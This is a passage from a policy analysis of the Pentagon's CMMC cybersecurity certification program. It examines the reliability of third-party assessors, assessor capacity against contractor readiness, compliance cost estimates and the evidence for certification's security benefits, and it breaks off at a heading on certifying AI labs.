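In the experiment, the outsiders whom the factories paid missed nearly all the violations. This also weakens a common argument for certification, that an outsider must be better than a company assessing itself. An assessor whom the contractor chooses and pays could in principle add little besides cost.

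### How far the result carries over

None of the four changes is a regular part of CMMC. Contractors choose their C3PAOs and negotiate the price, DoD rechecks a certificate only when it has reason to doubt the result, and assessors' pay does not depend on their accuracy. But there are several reasons not to assume that C3PAOs are as unreliable as Gujarat's auditors were.

A pollution reading is one number, and a second team with the same instrument should get nearly the same one. Assessors have more room to disagree honestly about whether a company "periodically" reviews its risks. A lenient assessor can therefore more easily favor a client without lying, and that favoritism is harder to prove with a recheck. CMMC rechecks would probably work best on requirements with a clear answer, such as whether administrators use multifactor authentication.

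C3PAOs may also start from a different position than Gujarat's auditors did. Factories in Gujarat often paid too little for a proper audit, so an auditor who did honest work might have lost money. C3PAOs must pass DIBCAC's assessment of their own systems, record a result for every objective and have a separate assessor review each file. These requirements don't remove the wish to please a client, but they make results harder to invent and leave more evidence when someone does.

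On the other hand, a contractor may put more pressure on its assessor than a factory does, because it may lose its largest customer if it fails its Level 2 assessment. The pressure is lower during the suspension, because no new DoD contract can require a certificate, though a prime contractor still may.

The experiment also tested the changes mainly as a package, so it does not show how much of the improvement DoD would get from random assignment without rechecks, or from rechecks while contractors still chose their assessors. Random assignment also has a drawback in cybersecurity, because a machine shop might be assigned a team that has only assessed software companies. DoD could reduce that risk by drawing at random from C3PAOs with relevant experience, but a narrow specialty might have only two or three.

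DoD could run a cheap first test, based on the Gujarat findings, by looking in eMASS for the equivalent of readings just under the limit. Some unmet requirements block certification, while others can go into a plan of action. If a C3PAO's clients often failed requirements that can be deferred but almost never failed those that block certification, its assessors might be steering their findings toward a pass. Well-prepared clients would produce a similar pattern, since they fix the problems that block certification first, so DoD would have to compare C3PAOs that have similar clients and visit a few companies before drawing any conclusion.

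### Is fear of losing the business enough?

Defenders of private assessors can reply that a C3PAO has too much to lose by issuing a false certificate. It has spent heavily to get authorized, its business depends on trust, and being caught even once could end its authorization. The False Claims Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes a false claim, so a C3PAO that certified a company it knew had failed could be sued along with its client.

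The argument has some force for large C3PAOs, but less for small ones. Suppose every assessment brings in $50,000, and passing one weak client earns the C3PAO one extra assessment later. If someone finds out, the C3PAO loses a year's revenue. A company that does 40 assessments a year would risk $2 million to gain $50,000, so leniency would lose money on average if the chance of exposure were above 2.5 percent. For a company that does two a year, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent.

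Most C3PAOs are probably closer to the small end. By February 2026 they had issued 932 certificates, or about ten for each of the 92 companies authorized two months earlier. At ten certificates a year, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 10 percent for the threat to work. The suspension weakens the threat further, because a C3PAO that expects little future business has less to lose.

It is hard to find evidence that poor assessments are likely to be exposed. There is no publicly known case of the Cyber AB punishing a C3PAO, and there appears to be no reported False Claims Act case against one over a poor assessment. Such a case would be hard to win because a prosecutor would have to prove that the assessor knew the result was false or recklessly ignored the truth. An assessor who checked four accounts out of 200 and found nothing wrong could usually defend the sample size as a matter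 of judgment.

Auditors in markets of this kind can earn a reputation for accuracy. In a companion study, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo and colleagues found that some auditors in Gujarat were accurate even under the old system. They seemed to earn more, though the estimates were imprecise, and their clients suffered fewer costly penalties. Some factories were apparently willing to pay for an auditor the regulator trusted. But enough others wanted a cheap pass that bad auditors stayed in business and the market as a whole remained unreliable.

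Some contractors may likewise prefer a strict C3PAO, especially if a prime contractor knows which certificates to trust. Redspin evidently thinks accreditation is worth advertising. DoD's database weakens the incentive to choose a strict C3PAO, because a company gets the same status whether its C3PAO was careful or careless. DoD could strengthen the incentive by publishing how each C3PAO's results compare with later rechecks.

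That would require regular rechecks, which DoD could introduce while still letting contractors choose their assessors. If DoD rechecked one certificate in 20 at random and each recheck cost as much as the original assessment, a 5 percent surcharge on assessment fees would cover the cost. A contractor would pay an extra $2,500 on a $50,000 assessment. Finding people to do the rechecks would be a larger obstacle, because DIBCAC has few assessors to spare and having a C3PAO recheck a competitor's work would create a new conflict of interest.

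## Is the shortage one of assessors or of contractors ready to be assessed?

Before the July 2026 suspension, CMMC was mainly short of contractors that were ready for an assessment and had a reason to buy one. C3PAOs were issuing roughly 220 certificates a month, and their assessors could probably have handled more, even under cautious assumptions. But DoD expected more than 76,000 companies to need a certificate eventually, which would take about 2,100 assessments a month. The assessors available in 2026 probably could not have met that demand.

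### How many assessors there are

According to GAO, in December 2025 there were 92 authorized assessment organizations (C3PAOs), and another 28 candidates were in the last two stages of authorization. GAO also reported 633 certified assessors (CCAs), including 290 lead assessors.

Most later counts come from the Cyber AB, which publishes some and gives others at public meetings. Elevate Consult reported figures from the February 2026 meeting, and PJR's *CMMC April 2026 Town Hall Update* (2026) has those from April. PreVeil (2026) reported what Matt Travis, the Cyber AB's chief executive, told contractors in June. The July 2026 figures are from the Cyber AB's *Statement on the Department of War's Suspension of CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026).

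| Date | C3PAOs | CCAs | Level 2 certificates so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Not given | 455 | 269 | ISI Defense (vendor) |
| December 2025 | 92 | 633 | Not given | GAO |
| February 2026 | 98 | 748 | 932 | Elevate Consult (vendor) |
| April 2026 | 103 | Not given | About 1,100 | PJR (vendor) |
| June 2026 | 105 | Not given | About 1,600 | PreVeil (vendor) |
| July 2026 | 110 | Over 1,000 | Nearly 2,000 | The Cyber AB |
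| August 2026 | Over 110 | Over 1,100 | About 2,000 | The Cyber AB |

C3PAOs issued an average of about 220 certificates a month between February and July. The totals are too rounded to give a reliable figure for any single month, and neither DoD nor the Cyber AB appears to have published a newer count.

The number of CCAs more than tripled between February 2025, when there were 314, and August 2026, but it could have grown faster. By July 2025, 939 people had applied to become CCAs, and fewer than half had a certificate. Travis blames the government background investigations, which take several months and depend on federal funding. Summit 7's *Monthly Cyber AB Town Hall Recap* reported in January 2026 that a lapse in appropriations would delay the investigations and possibly the authorization of new C3PAOs, although assessments would continue.

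The number of C3PAOs grew slowly, by 18 in the seven months to July 2026. In February, another 547 companies were applicants. GAO's figure of 28 covers only candidates in the last two stages, so most of the 547 were presumably at an earlier stage or had stalled. The slow growth matters less than it may seem, because existing C3PAOs can hire more assessors.

Critics of CMMC often overlook the difference between assessment companies and assessors. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares more than 100,000 contractors with roughly 100 assessors, and quotes DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as telling reporters that "the math just simply doesn't math". The SBA (2026) also refers to "about 100 approved assessors". Those 100 are companies, which could draw on more than 1,000 certified assessors, or about ten each.

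### How many companies need an assessment

Estimates of demand vary almost as much as descriptions of supply. DoD estimates that more than 76,000 companies of all sizes would need a C3PAO certificate. Among vendors, CyberSheath (2026) uses roughly 80,000, and PreVeil expects 100,000 companies to need assessments over three years. The SBA puts the number of small businesses alone at more than 120,000.

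The SBA does not explain its figure of 120,000. Its announcement says Phase II requires either a self-assessment or an outside one, so the figure may include many companies that would never have needed a C3PAO. DoD's estimate is more useful because it separates the two kinds of assessment, but it is still a forecast. Demand would be higher if prime contractors asked for certificates from suppliers that hold no CUI, and lower if DoD marked less information as CUI.

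The requirement would have reached these companies one contract at a time, so not all of them would have needed a certificate on November 10, 2026. According to Summit 7's *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review* (2026), about 2,300 contracts were due to require C3PAO assessments during Phase II. One contract may involve a single machine shop or dozens of suppliers, so this figure does not show how many companies would have had to hire a C3PAO in the first year.

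### How long it would take to certify everyone

A certificate lasts three years, so C3PAOs would have to complete about 2,111 assessments a month (76,000 ÷ 36) to keep 76,000 companies certified. *CMMC Bottleneck Coming* (2026), by ISI, a consultancy that prepares contractors for assessment, reports that C3PAOs issued 125 certificates in February 2026 and had the capacity for 1,496. The table shows what each rate would mean.

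| Certificates a month | Where the rate comes from | Time to certify 76,000 companies once | Most companies certified at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | Actual output in February 2026, per ISI | 51 years | 4,500 |
| 220 | Average output from February to July 2026 | 29 years | 7,900 |
| 1,496 | Capacity in February 2026, per ISI | 4.2 years | 54,000 |
| 2,111 | Rate needed for a three-year cycle | 3 years | 76,000 |

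The last column is the more realistic measure. At 125 certificates a month, C3PAOs would never finish, because after three years they would spend all their time renewing the first 4,500.

No one expected output to stay that low. But even if Travis was right that there would be enough assessors by the end of 2028, many companies would still be waiting then. If monthly output rose steadily from 220 in July 2026 to 2,111 in December 2028, C3PAOs would issue about 34,000 more certificates. With the 2,000 already issued, that is less than half of the 76,000. ISI, which in February expected assessor numbers to keep growing, did not project full compliance until October 2030.

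### The evidence for too few assessors

Complaints about waiting times were common before the suspension. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who described long waits for assessments and wanted thousands of C3PAOs instead of about 100. One of them, Payam Pourkhomami, who runs an IT company that is not a C3PAO, estimated that only about 1 percent of the 100,000 companies that needed a Level 2 certificate had one.

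In June Travis said that the 105 C3PAOs were "all pretty busy" and that some had no openings until the following year. A machine shop that called one of the fully booked C3PAOs in June might have waited more than six months, past the planned start of Phase II. The SBA argued that a rush for certificates would have raised the price of assessments, delayed certification and shut qualified suppliers out of defense contracts.

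None of these sources gives an average wait. The "some" C3PAOs with full calendars may be the best-known ones, while a newer C3PAO could start an assessment next month. A C3PAO may also have a full calendar because it chooses to schedule few assessments, perhaps because its assessors have other work. A low share of certified companies does not by itself show a shortage of assessors, because the share would be just as low if few companies had asked for an assessment.

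Many of the people who warned of long waits had something to sell. Companies that offer CMMC software or consulting gain customers if contractors believe they must act now. Travis had a similar reason to encourage early bookings, although he was also admitting a weakness in the system he oversees.

### The evidence for too few ready contractors

ISI says the shortage is of contractors ready to be assessed. By its count, C3PAOs used only 8 percent of their capacity in February 2026, and average use had stayed below 10 percent since the program began. It says so many companies are unready that assessors spend their time advising them and running mock assessments.

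ISI does not explain how it arrived at a capacity of 1,496, but the number is exactly twice the 748 CCAs certified at the time. It probably assumed that a team of two could complete four assessments a month. That assumption is optimistic because it leaves out the third CCA who must review each assessment for quality, and it treats every CCA as a full-time assessor, though some surely have other jobs.

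A more cautious estimate uses Elevate Consult's count of 110 assessments in progress that same month. If each assessment fully occupied three CCAs, the 110 assessments would have taken up 330 of the 748 CCAs, or 44 percent. The true share probably lies between 8 and 44 percent, because assessors can start planning one assessment while they finish another. Even at 44 percent, more than half of the assessors would have been free.

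Summit 7, which sells compliance services to contractors, also rejects the idea of a shortage. It calculated that there were enough CCAs and leads in April 2026 to form about 255 teams, and it says a significant share of companies fail the checks that come before an assessment. At one assessment a week each, those teams could complete about 13,000 a year. That would cover the 2,300 contracts expected in Phase II if each contract involved fewer than six companies that still needed a certificate, but it is only about half of the 25,000 a year implied by DoD's long-term estimate. There may therefore be enough assessors for the first year of Phase II but too few for the full program.

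ISI and Summit 7 earn money by getting contractors ready, so they have a reason to emphasize unreadiness. But others describe the same problem. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that DoD ordered the suspension probably in part because companies were having difficulty meeting the existing standards. Travis said in June that companies struggled most with defining the assessment scope, though he called this evidence anecdotal. A contractor that does not know which of its computers hold drawings cannot start an assessment, even if assessors are available.

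Contractors who aren't ready also take up assessors' time. C3PAOs may run mock assessments, as long as they follow a formal procedure and give no advice on fixing the problems they find. A full mock assessment can take about as much work as a real one but produces no certificate. If every company bought one from a C3PAO before its real assessment, the same assessors could certify only about half as many companies.

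Most contractors did not yet need a certificate, a simpler reason for the low numbers that both explanations leave out. CSIS notes that some DoD program offices had begun to ask for one in 2026, and some prime contractors had too, but Phase II had not started. A ready company might sensibly have waited, since an early certificate also expires early. Low use of assessors in February 2026 therefore cannot show that there would have been enough of them once DoD required certificates.

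### What 1,100 assessors could handle

Whether the August 2026 workforce was large enough depends on how many CCAs actually do assessments and how many assessments each can take on. Each assessment needs three CCAs, including the quality reviewer. The table gives the monthly capacity of 1,100 CCAs under three assumptions.

| CCAs who do assessments | Assessments each one joins per month | Assessments completed per month |
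|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 1,467 |
| Half | 4 | 733 |
| Half | 2 | 367 |

All three results are well above the 220 certificates a month that C3PAOs were issuing and well below the 2,111 needed under DoD's estimate. To reach 2,111, every CCA would have to join almost six assessments a month. The three results are slightly pessimistic because a quality reviewer spends less time on an assessment than the team does.

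Travis's proposal to have two CCAs instead of three handle an assessment would raise capacity by half wherever it applied. If it applied to every company, the figure in the first line of the table would rise to 2,200, just above the target. But Travis has small, well-organized companies in mind, and not every CCA will work as a full-time assessor.

DoD could replace much of this guesswork with a short survey asking each C3PAO for its earliest open assessment date, how many companies it turned away because it had no assessors, and how many it turned away because they were not ready. If ready companies were waiting months while C3PAOs turned others down for lack of staff, the shortage would be one of assessors. If most C3PAOs could start within a few weeks, DoD would have to explain why it cited a shortage. Neither DoD nor the Cyber AB appears to have published such data.

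### DoD's missing plan and its reliance on waivers

In a March 2026 audit, GAO criticized DoD for failing to plan for a possible shortage of assessors. GAO found that DoD's planning documents fully covered all but one of seven elements of a good strategy, the outside factors that could keep the program from meeting its goals. DoD relied on private companies to supply enough assessors but had not documented what it would do if they did not.

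DoD officials told GAO that they had not assessed these factors because they were outside DoD's control, and that they did not know they had to document them. GAO answered that DoD should plan for these factors because it cannot control them, and cited DoD's own risk guide for acquisition programs, which calls for contingency plans for outside risks.

The officials' fallback was to waive the assessment requirement for a purchase, which a January 2025 memorandum allowed senior acquisition officials to do. For example, if DoD needed a missile part and none of the three shops that could make it had a certificate, a waiver would let DoD buy the part without waiting for a C3PAO assessment.

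GAO was concerned that waivers do not add any assessors and are not available for all work. The memorandum rules them out for work that requires contractors with security clearances, so those contractors' suppliers would still need certificates even if nobody could assess them in time. GAO's larger concern was that DoD might use waivers so often that they defeated the purpose of CMMC, because DoD would again be relying on companies' own claims about their cybersecurity.

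Only about 2,000 companies had certificates when DoD suspended Phase II, less than 3 percent of those DoD expected to need one. CSIS thinks Phase II might have required many waivers to avoid disrupting purchases.

DoD accepted GAO's recommendation, and in a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Watchdog urges DOD to address external factors affecting CMMC implementation*, Davies promised that DoD would assess and document the main outside factors, including assessor capacity, demand and changing requirements. Four months later, Davies suspended Phase II, partly because of a shortage of assessors. DoD does not appear to have published the promised assessment first, so outsiders cannot check whether DoD had better evidence of a shortage than the ratio of companies to C3PAOs.

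### Why uncertain demand keeps assessors scarce

C3PAOs have to hire assessors before they know how many customers they will have. Suppose a team of three costs a C3PAO $600,000 a year and each assessment brings in $50,000, so the team must do 12 a year to break even. The team would get 24 a year if DoD required certificates and 6 if DoD did not. Hiring the team makes sense only if the C3PAO thinks the chance of a requirement is above one in three, and each postponement lowers its estimate of that chance.

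Contractors that expect another delay will also put off their preparation, which leaves C3PAOs with fewer customers and even less reason to hire. If DoD then imposes the requirement, it will find both too few assessors and too few contractors ready to be assessed. Waivers can have the same effect as delays, because a contractor that expects a waiver has little reason to book an assessment.

The Cyber AB says that assessment companies (C3PAOs) have already been through a three-year pause while DoD wrote its rules. It adds that they cannot recover their investment by charging the government, as some defense contractors can, because they do not hold DoD contracts.

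A firm date would help, but a single deadline for everyone would create a short peak in demand. If all 76,000 companies sought certificates in the same year, C3PAOs would need to complete more than 6,300 assessments a month, then would have little work until renewals came due two years later. Few C3PAOs would hire and train people for that. DoD phased in the requirement partly to avoid this problem by giving the assessment industry time to grow.

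Changes to the standard could also hold back the supply of assessors. Cyber AB and CAICO officials told GAO that new training and exam materials could take up to a year after DoD finished its rules and guidance. If DoD moves CMMC to Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171, as its task force has suggested, some would-be assessors may wait for the new course.

### What the suspension did to assessment companies

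The suspension removed the requirement that would have brought C3PAOs most of their future customers, but it did not stop their work. NSF, an authorized C3PAO, told clients in its *CMMC 48 CFR Phase 2 60 Day Pause FAQs* (2026) that they could still book assessments and recommended keeping the dates they had. NSF sells assessments, so it had an incentive to reassure customers. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, more cautiously advised contractors to keep a record of any planned assessment and preserve their ability to resume it.

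The best evidence about demand comes from a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, another C3PAO. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2 percent of the contractors surveyed were still working toward certification or already had a certificate. Another 21.9 percent had delayed or significantly slowed their work toward certification. The survey also found that 20.3 percent had paused their spending on certification and 3.1 percent had reduced it.

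C3PAOs may have lost more business than these figures show. The 78.2 percent includes companies that already had certificates and would not need another assessment for up to three years. Companies that answer a C3PAO's survey are also likely to be more interested in certification than most. The percentages would fit a sample as small as 64 companies. With a sample that small, the share that had slowed down could easily be anywhere from 13 to 34 percent.

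Prime contractors now matter more to C3PAOs than DoD does, because a subcontractor whose largest customer still wants a certificate has to get one, whatever DoD requires. Of the primes in the survey, 23.3 percent were relaxing the Phase II requirements for their subcontractors and 39.5 percent had not decided. Among subcontractors, 76.6 percent had heard nothing from their primes about the pause.

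No C3PAO appears to have published figures on layoffs or lost revenue, and the Cyber AB's counts of certificates are rounded too coarsely to show a drop. The number of CCAs kept rising in the month after the suspension, but the new assessors had probably started their training and background checks long before it.

Many C3PAOs had little certification work to lose. At 220 certificates a month, the average C3PAO had about ten CCAs and completed two assessments a month, and the average CCA worked on fewer than one. C3PAOs with consulting or other security work can probably wait for DoD's decision. Those that hired mainly for November 2026 are in a worse position, and their assessors may move to other jobs.

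DoD formalized the pause on September 3, according to MeriTalk. Travis has an obvious interest in warning that the industry could not survive another long pause, but the risk to DoD is real. If assessors leave before the pause ends, vetting their replacements will take months. A restart at short notice could then cause the shortage that DoD gave as a reason for the pause.

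## Does certification buy enough security for its cost?

DoD estimates that outside certification costs a small contractor about $67,000 more over three years than a self-assessment. It justified the program without estimating how many thefts of CUI that money would prevent, so nobody has shown whether it is well spent. The much larger figures cited in the political case for relief are mainly the cost of the security controls, which a contractor that holds CUI must have anyway.

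### What DoD counted

The Department of Defense (2024) estimated the cost of each kind of check when it issued the program rule. The table includes the yearly affirmations.

| Check | Small company | Larger company | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment | $5,977 | $4,042 | 1 year |
| Level 2 self-assessment | $37,196 | $48,827 | 3 years |
| Level 2 certification by a C3PAO | $104,670 | $117,768 | 3 years |
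| Level 3 assessment, on top of Level 2 certification | $12,802 | $44,445 | 3 years |

GAO gives these estimates as a range from $4,042 to $117,768, but the low figure covers one year of the cheapest check and the high figure covers three years of the Level 2 certificate. The Level 1 estimate is higher for small companies because DoD assumed that they would hire an outside IT provider at about $260 an hour, while larger companies would use their own staff.

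The C3PAO's fee is less than a third of what a small company spends on Level 2 certification. DoD's estimate for the initial assessment and affirmation, $101,752, breaks down as follows:

- $31,234 for the C3PAO, whose three-person team works 120 hours in total
- $45,809 for the outside IT provider, which spends 176 hours helping the company prepare and take part
- $24,709 for the company's own staff, nearly all of it a director's time

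The machine shop would therefore pay more for help with the assessment than for the assessment itself. Halving the C3PAO's fee would cut the three-year cost by only about 15 percent. Clearer guidance on what evidence to prepare might save more by reducing the hours the IT provider bills.

These estimates are for a company that has one network and passes on the first attempt. They leave out the cost of fixing anything the assessor finds.

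### Where the $600,000 comes from

The SBA estimates that total compliance costs can reach about $593,800 for a small firm that needs a C3PAO assessment and $388,600 for one that is allowed to assess itself. These figures are much higher than DoD's mainly because they include the cost of implementing security controls as well as the assessment.

DoD left the cost of security controls out of its estimates for Levels 1 and 2 because contractors already had to have them. By that reasoning, companies should have spent the money years ago, and CMMC did not cause the expense. DoD did count the controls at Level 3, where the 24 extra requirements are new. It expected a small company to spend $2.7 million at the start and $490,000 a year after that, and a larger company to spend $21.1 million at the start and $4.12 million a year after that.

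Critics count the cost of the Level 2 controls because a company has to pay for them no matter when they became mandatory. For a company seeking its first defense contract, the whole amount is a new expense. The SBA's approach is therefore better for judging whether CMMC keeps newcomers out, while DoD's is better for judging how much an outside check adds to the cost of a self-assessment.

A company that already meets all 110 requirements gets no safer when a C3PAO confirms it. Certification improves security only at companies that close gaps because an assessor is coming, and DoD left out the cost of closing those gaps. If DoD counts the better security as a benefit of certification, it should also count what those companies spend to achieve it.

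The SBA's figures are hard to check because its announcement does not show the calculation. The two figures differ by $205,200, nearly twice what DoD estimates a small company's entire certification costs, although firms must meet the same 110 requirements with or without certification. The SBA may have assumed much more expensive assessments, or that companies spend more on controls when an outsider will inspect them. Even if its figures are right, a small firm released from certification would save only about 35 percent of the total cost.

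Neither estimate includes the cost to DoD of losing suppliers, which GAO lists among the outside factors that could affect the program.

### What companies report paying

Good data on actual prices are scarce. Fractional CISO's *Three Ways to Fix CMMC For Small Businesses*, a vendor's blog post, puts the usual assessment fee at $30,000 to $75,000 and a small contractor's first year of Level 2 compliance at $50,000 to $200,000. DoD's fee estimate for small companies is at the bottom of that fee range. If the machine shop paid $75,000 for its assessment, its three-year cost would rise from about $105,000 to about $148,000.

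A survey conducted for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, found that 302 contractors budgeted an average of $155,204 a year for compliance, according to Poireault. That is about $466,000 over three years, which falls between the SBA's two figures, so the SBA's totals are plausible if they cover a similar period. But the sample included prime contractors, and a few large budgets could have raised the average.

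In the same survey, 53 percent called their budgets "just right" and another 24 percent said they had more than enough. This counts against the claim that the cost is too much for most contractors, but the survey left out any that had already given up defense work because of the expense.

In early 2026, the SBA's independent Office of Advocacy was still collecting small firms' experiences with CMMC and announced a roundtable on the program in *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification CMMC Program Small Business Impacts* (2026). DoD could get better figures by asking every newly certified company what it paid its C3PAO and consultants.

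### How much a certificate would have to prevent

By DoD's figures, certification costs a small company $67,474 more than self-assessment over three years, or about $22,500 a year. To pay for itself, certification must lower the yearly chance of a theft by $22,500 divided by the damage from one theft. The last column uses the SBA's difference of $205,200 instead, assuming it also covers three years.

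| Damage from one theft of CUI | Reduction needed, DoD's costs | Reduction needed, SBA's costs |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2.25 percentage points | 6.84 percentage points |
| $5 million | 0.45 percentage points | 1.37 percentage points |
| $50 million | 0.045 percentage points | 0.14 percentage points |

Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance each year of getting the shop's drawings, and losing them would do $5 million of damage. Certification would be worthwhile under DoD's cost estimate if it cut that chance to 0.55 percent or less, but under the SBA's estimate it would not be worthwhile even if it prevented every theft. If the shop held designs worth $50 million to an adversary, certification could easily be worth its cost under either estimate. This favors requiring certificates for the most sensitive CUI first, as a narrower restart of Phase II might do.

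If all 76,000 companies that DoD expected to need a C3PAO paid the extra $22,500, the total would be about $1.7 billion a year. DoD gave no comparable figure for the benefits. In the rule's benefits section, it cited a 2010 estimate that thieves took $300 billion of US intellectual property over computer networks every year, and a warning that Russian state-sponsored hackers had regularly targeted defense contractors with security clearances between January 2020 and February 2022. This is good evidence of a serious threat, but it does not show how much certification reduces it. The $300 billion estimate also covers the whole economy and is 16 years old.

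### What DoD has measured

In December 2021, GAO reported that DoD had no measures of CMMC's outcomes, such as reduced risk to sensitive information, and so would struggle to tell whether the program was making contractors more secure. DoD had planned to test the requirement on up to 15 purchases in fiscal year 2021 but had not included it in any. It had also not decided when or how to analyze the results.

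DoD accepted GAO's recommendations. In March 2023 its CMMC office produced metrics for adoption, quality, capacity and cost, along with a plan to match anonymized assessment results to the NIST requirements and look for trends. GAO then closed the recommendations as implemented.

GAO closed these recommendations based on DoD's plans, because the program rule was still 21 months from taking effect and there were no CMMC certificates to analyze. The plans also seem to fall short of what GAO first asked for. Metrics on adoption, capacity and cost describe how the program runs. Matching assessment results to requirements would show if, for example, 30 percent of companies fail on vulnerability scanning, but DoD would also need breach data to find out whether those companies lose more CUI. DoD does not appear to have published results from either set of metrics.

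The most useful study would compare breaches, penetration test results or insurance claims at companies with high and low scores, or with and without certificates. DoD cited no such study in the benefits section of its rule, and GAO cited none in its March 2026 audit. The case for certification therefore rests on reasoning, for example that multifactor authentication makes a stolen password less useful and that a company is more likely to install it if an assessor will check.

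Contractors' opinions offer some evidence that certification improves security, though companies may believe they are safer when they are not. MeriTalk reports that in Redspin's summer 2026 survey, 75 percent of respondents saw value in Level 2 certification beyond eligibility for contracts. Of those, 58.3 percent cited better security, which is about 44 percent of everyone surveyed.

Certification also leaves out some kinds of harm, such as lost production. Davies complained in September that CMMC did nothing to build "cyber resilience for a manufacturing line", as Harper reported. If an attacker shut down the shop's milling machines without copying a drawing, DoD would get its missile fins late even though no information had leaked. The 110 requirements are meant to protect information, though some would also make such an attack harder.

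### The three years between assessments

Davies also objects to point-in-time assessments because attackers and networks keep changing between them. The machine shop could pass in January and misconfigure a replacement firewall in March, almost three years before its next assessment.

Defenders of the program can answer that contractors still have duties between assessments. They must affirm their compliance every year, report incidents, and meet requirements that involve ongoing work, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and reviewing logs.

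These duties fill only part of the gap. DoD estimates that a small company will spend about 12 hours on each yearly affirmation, with four from a director and eight from an IT specialist. The C3PAO's team alone spends 120 hours on the original assessment. Twelve hours is enough to ask whether anything important has changed, but not to test 110 requirements again. The official also relies on the company's own staff, who may not know that the new firewall is letting traffic through. The company can report an incident only after somebody has noticed an intruder.

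More frequent assessments would improve security but cost more. Suppose that each year one certified company in ten lets an important control lapse and does not find out until its next assessment. With assessments every three years, about 14 percent of companies would have such a lapse at any given time. Yearly assessments would reduce that to about 5 percent but triple the number of assessments, and C3PAOs probably could not keep up with even the three-year cycle.

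The objection is a good reason to add automated monitoring between assessments but a poor reason to replace certification with self-assessment, since Level 2 self-assessments are just as infrequent.

### A standard from 2020

Level 2 still uses Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, which NIST issued in February 2020 and updated in January 2021. NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024, five months before DoD issued the final program rule. A company certified in December 2026 could rely on its assessment until December 2029, when the Revision 2 requirements would be almost ten years old.

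DoD's reason for delaying the move to Revision 3 is largely procedural. The program rule adopts Revision 2 by name, so NIST cannot change a contractor's CMMC duties by publishing a new edition. DoD says in the rule that it will use rulemaking to keep up with new standards and threats. Revision 3 came out after DoD had published its proposal based on Revision 2, and switching then would have meant changing the requirements after companies had commented on them.

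That explanation was reasonable in October 2024 but has become less convincing. More than two years later, DoD has not completed an update, and GAO listed evolving requirements among the risks that DoD had not properly planned for. The procedure does benefit contractors and assessors, who need a stable target.

The standard's age probably does less harm than contractors' failure to meet it. Multifactor authentication and prompt software updates still work as they did in 2020, and both were on DIBCAC's 2022 list of the requirements that contractors failed most often. A company that has not met Revision 2 would gain more from doing so than from waiting for its replacement. The objection would be stronger if critics could point to thefts that Revision 3 would have prevented and Revision 2 did not. The suspension also leaves the older standard in use, because self-assessments use Revision 2 too.

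### Contractors' doubts about their own scores

With certification suspended, its value depends partly on how reliable self-assessment is. The CyberSheath survey, published on August 20, 2026, gives some reason for concern about that reliability. For the survey, Merrill Research questioned 195 prime contractors and 118 subcontractors, with 11 companies counted in both groups.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
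|---|---|---|---|
| Average self-assessed score, out of 110 | Below zero | +33 | +51 |
| Extremely or very confident that the score is accurate | 94% | 89% | 65% |

Contractors' scores rose while confidence in those scores fell. MeriTalk's *Study* also reports that spending on cybersecurity rose, so some of the improvement may be real. But a company with the average score of 51 would still be 37 points short of the minimum for conditional Level 2 status, and only 1 percent of respondents felt completely prepared for certification.

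The survey took place in May, two months before the suspension, so the suspension cannot have caused the loss of confidence. Contractors were expecting outside assessments in November, and many had probably begun to examine their own evidence more closely. If that is why they became less sure, the approaching assessments were making them more realistic, and their confidence could now recover simply because no assessment is imminent.

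CyberSheath gains customers when contractors worry about compliance, and doubt about a score does not prove that the score is wrong. But the fall of 24 percentage points is too large to be due to chance alone if the yearly samples were similar. The software company Kiteworks released another survey in the same week. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, found the two surveys consistent, although the title refers to rising confidence. A company may become more confident about CMMC in general but trust its own score less.

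In the CyberSheath survey, 90 percent of contractors favored a legal mandate for minimum cybersecurity standards, and 77 percent thought that complying with DoD's rules meaningfully improved national security. But contractors who support minimum standards may not support having to pay a C3PAO, and 74 percent wanted the rules to be easier to implement.

Redspin's survey is more reassuring. Between 75 and 84 percent of respondents, depending on the type of security spending, reported no change in the months after the suspension. Most companies had apparently not begun to dismantle their security measures, though a few months is too short to show whether they will renew them.

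### Which data would settle the question

SPRS, eMASS and contractors' incident reports already contain much of the data DoD needs for a first look. By October 2024, DIBCAC had also assessed 357 organizations, including DoD's major prime contractors. DoD could match these records to compare how often companies with high and low scores suffer thefts.

The comparison could easily mislead. Companies that volunteered for certificates were probably more secure to begin with. DIBCAC chooses which companies to assess partly by how important and threatened they are, so those companies may suffer more attacks regardless of their scores. A company that monitors its network well also finds and reports more intrusions, so it could appear less secure than a company that misses them.

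Penetration tests would avoid the reporting problem, because the tester knows whether the break-in worked. The National Security Agency (NSA) already offers defense contractors free automated penetration testing, and more than 500 were using it in August 2025, according to GAO. The NSA also scans the internet-facing systems of more than 1,300 contractors.

A trial could also remove the bias that volunteers introduce. DoD could recruit 300 small companies that hold CUI but have no certificate, and pay for C3PAOs to assess half of them, chosen by lottery. The rest would assess themselves. A year later, testers who did not know which companies had certificates would try to break into all 300. If they succeeded at 40 percent of the self-assessed companies and 25 percent of the certified ones, the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At DoD's estimated fee,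 the 150 assessments would cost about $4.7 million.

A study that counted actual thefts would need far more companies because thefts are rarer. To detect a fall in the theft rate from 2 percent a year to 1 percent with the same reliability, DoD would need to follow about 2,300 companies in each group for a year, and only about 2,000 had certificates in August 2026. DoD would also have to estimate what each theft costs, because halving the number of stolen drawings could be worth far more or far less than $1.7 billion a year.

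## What carries over to certifying the security of AI labs

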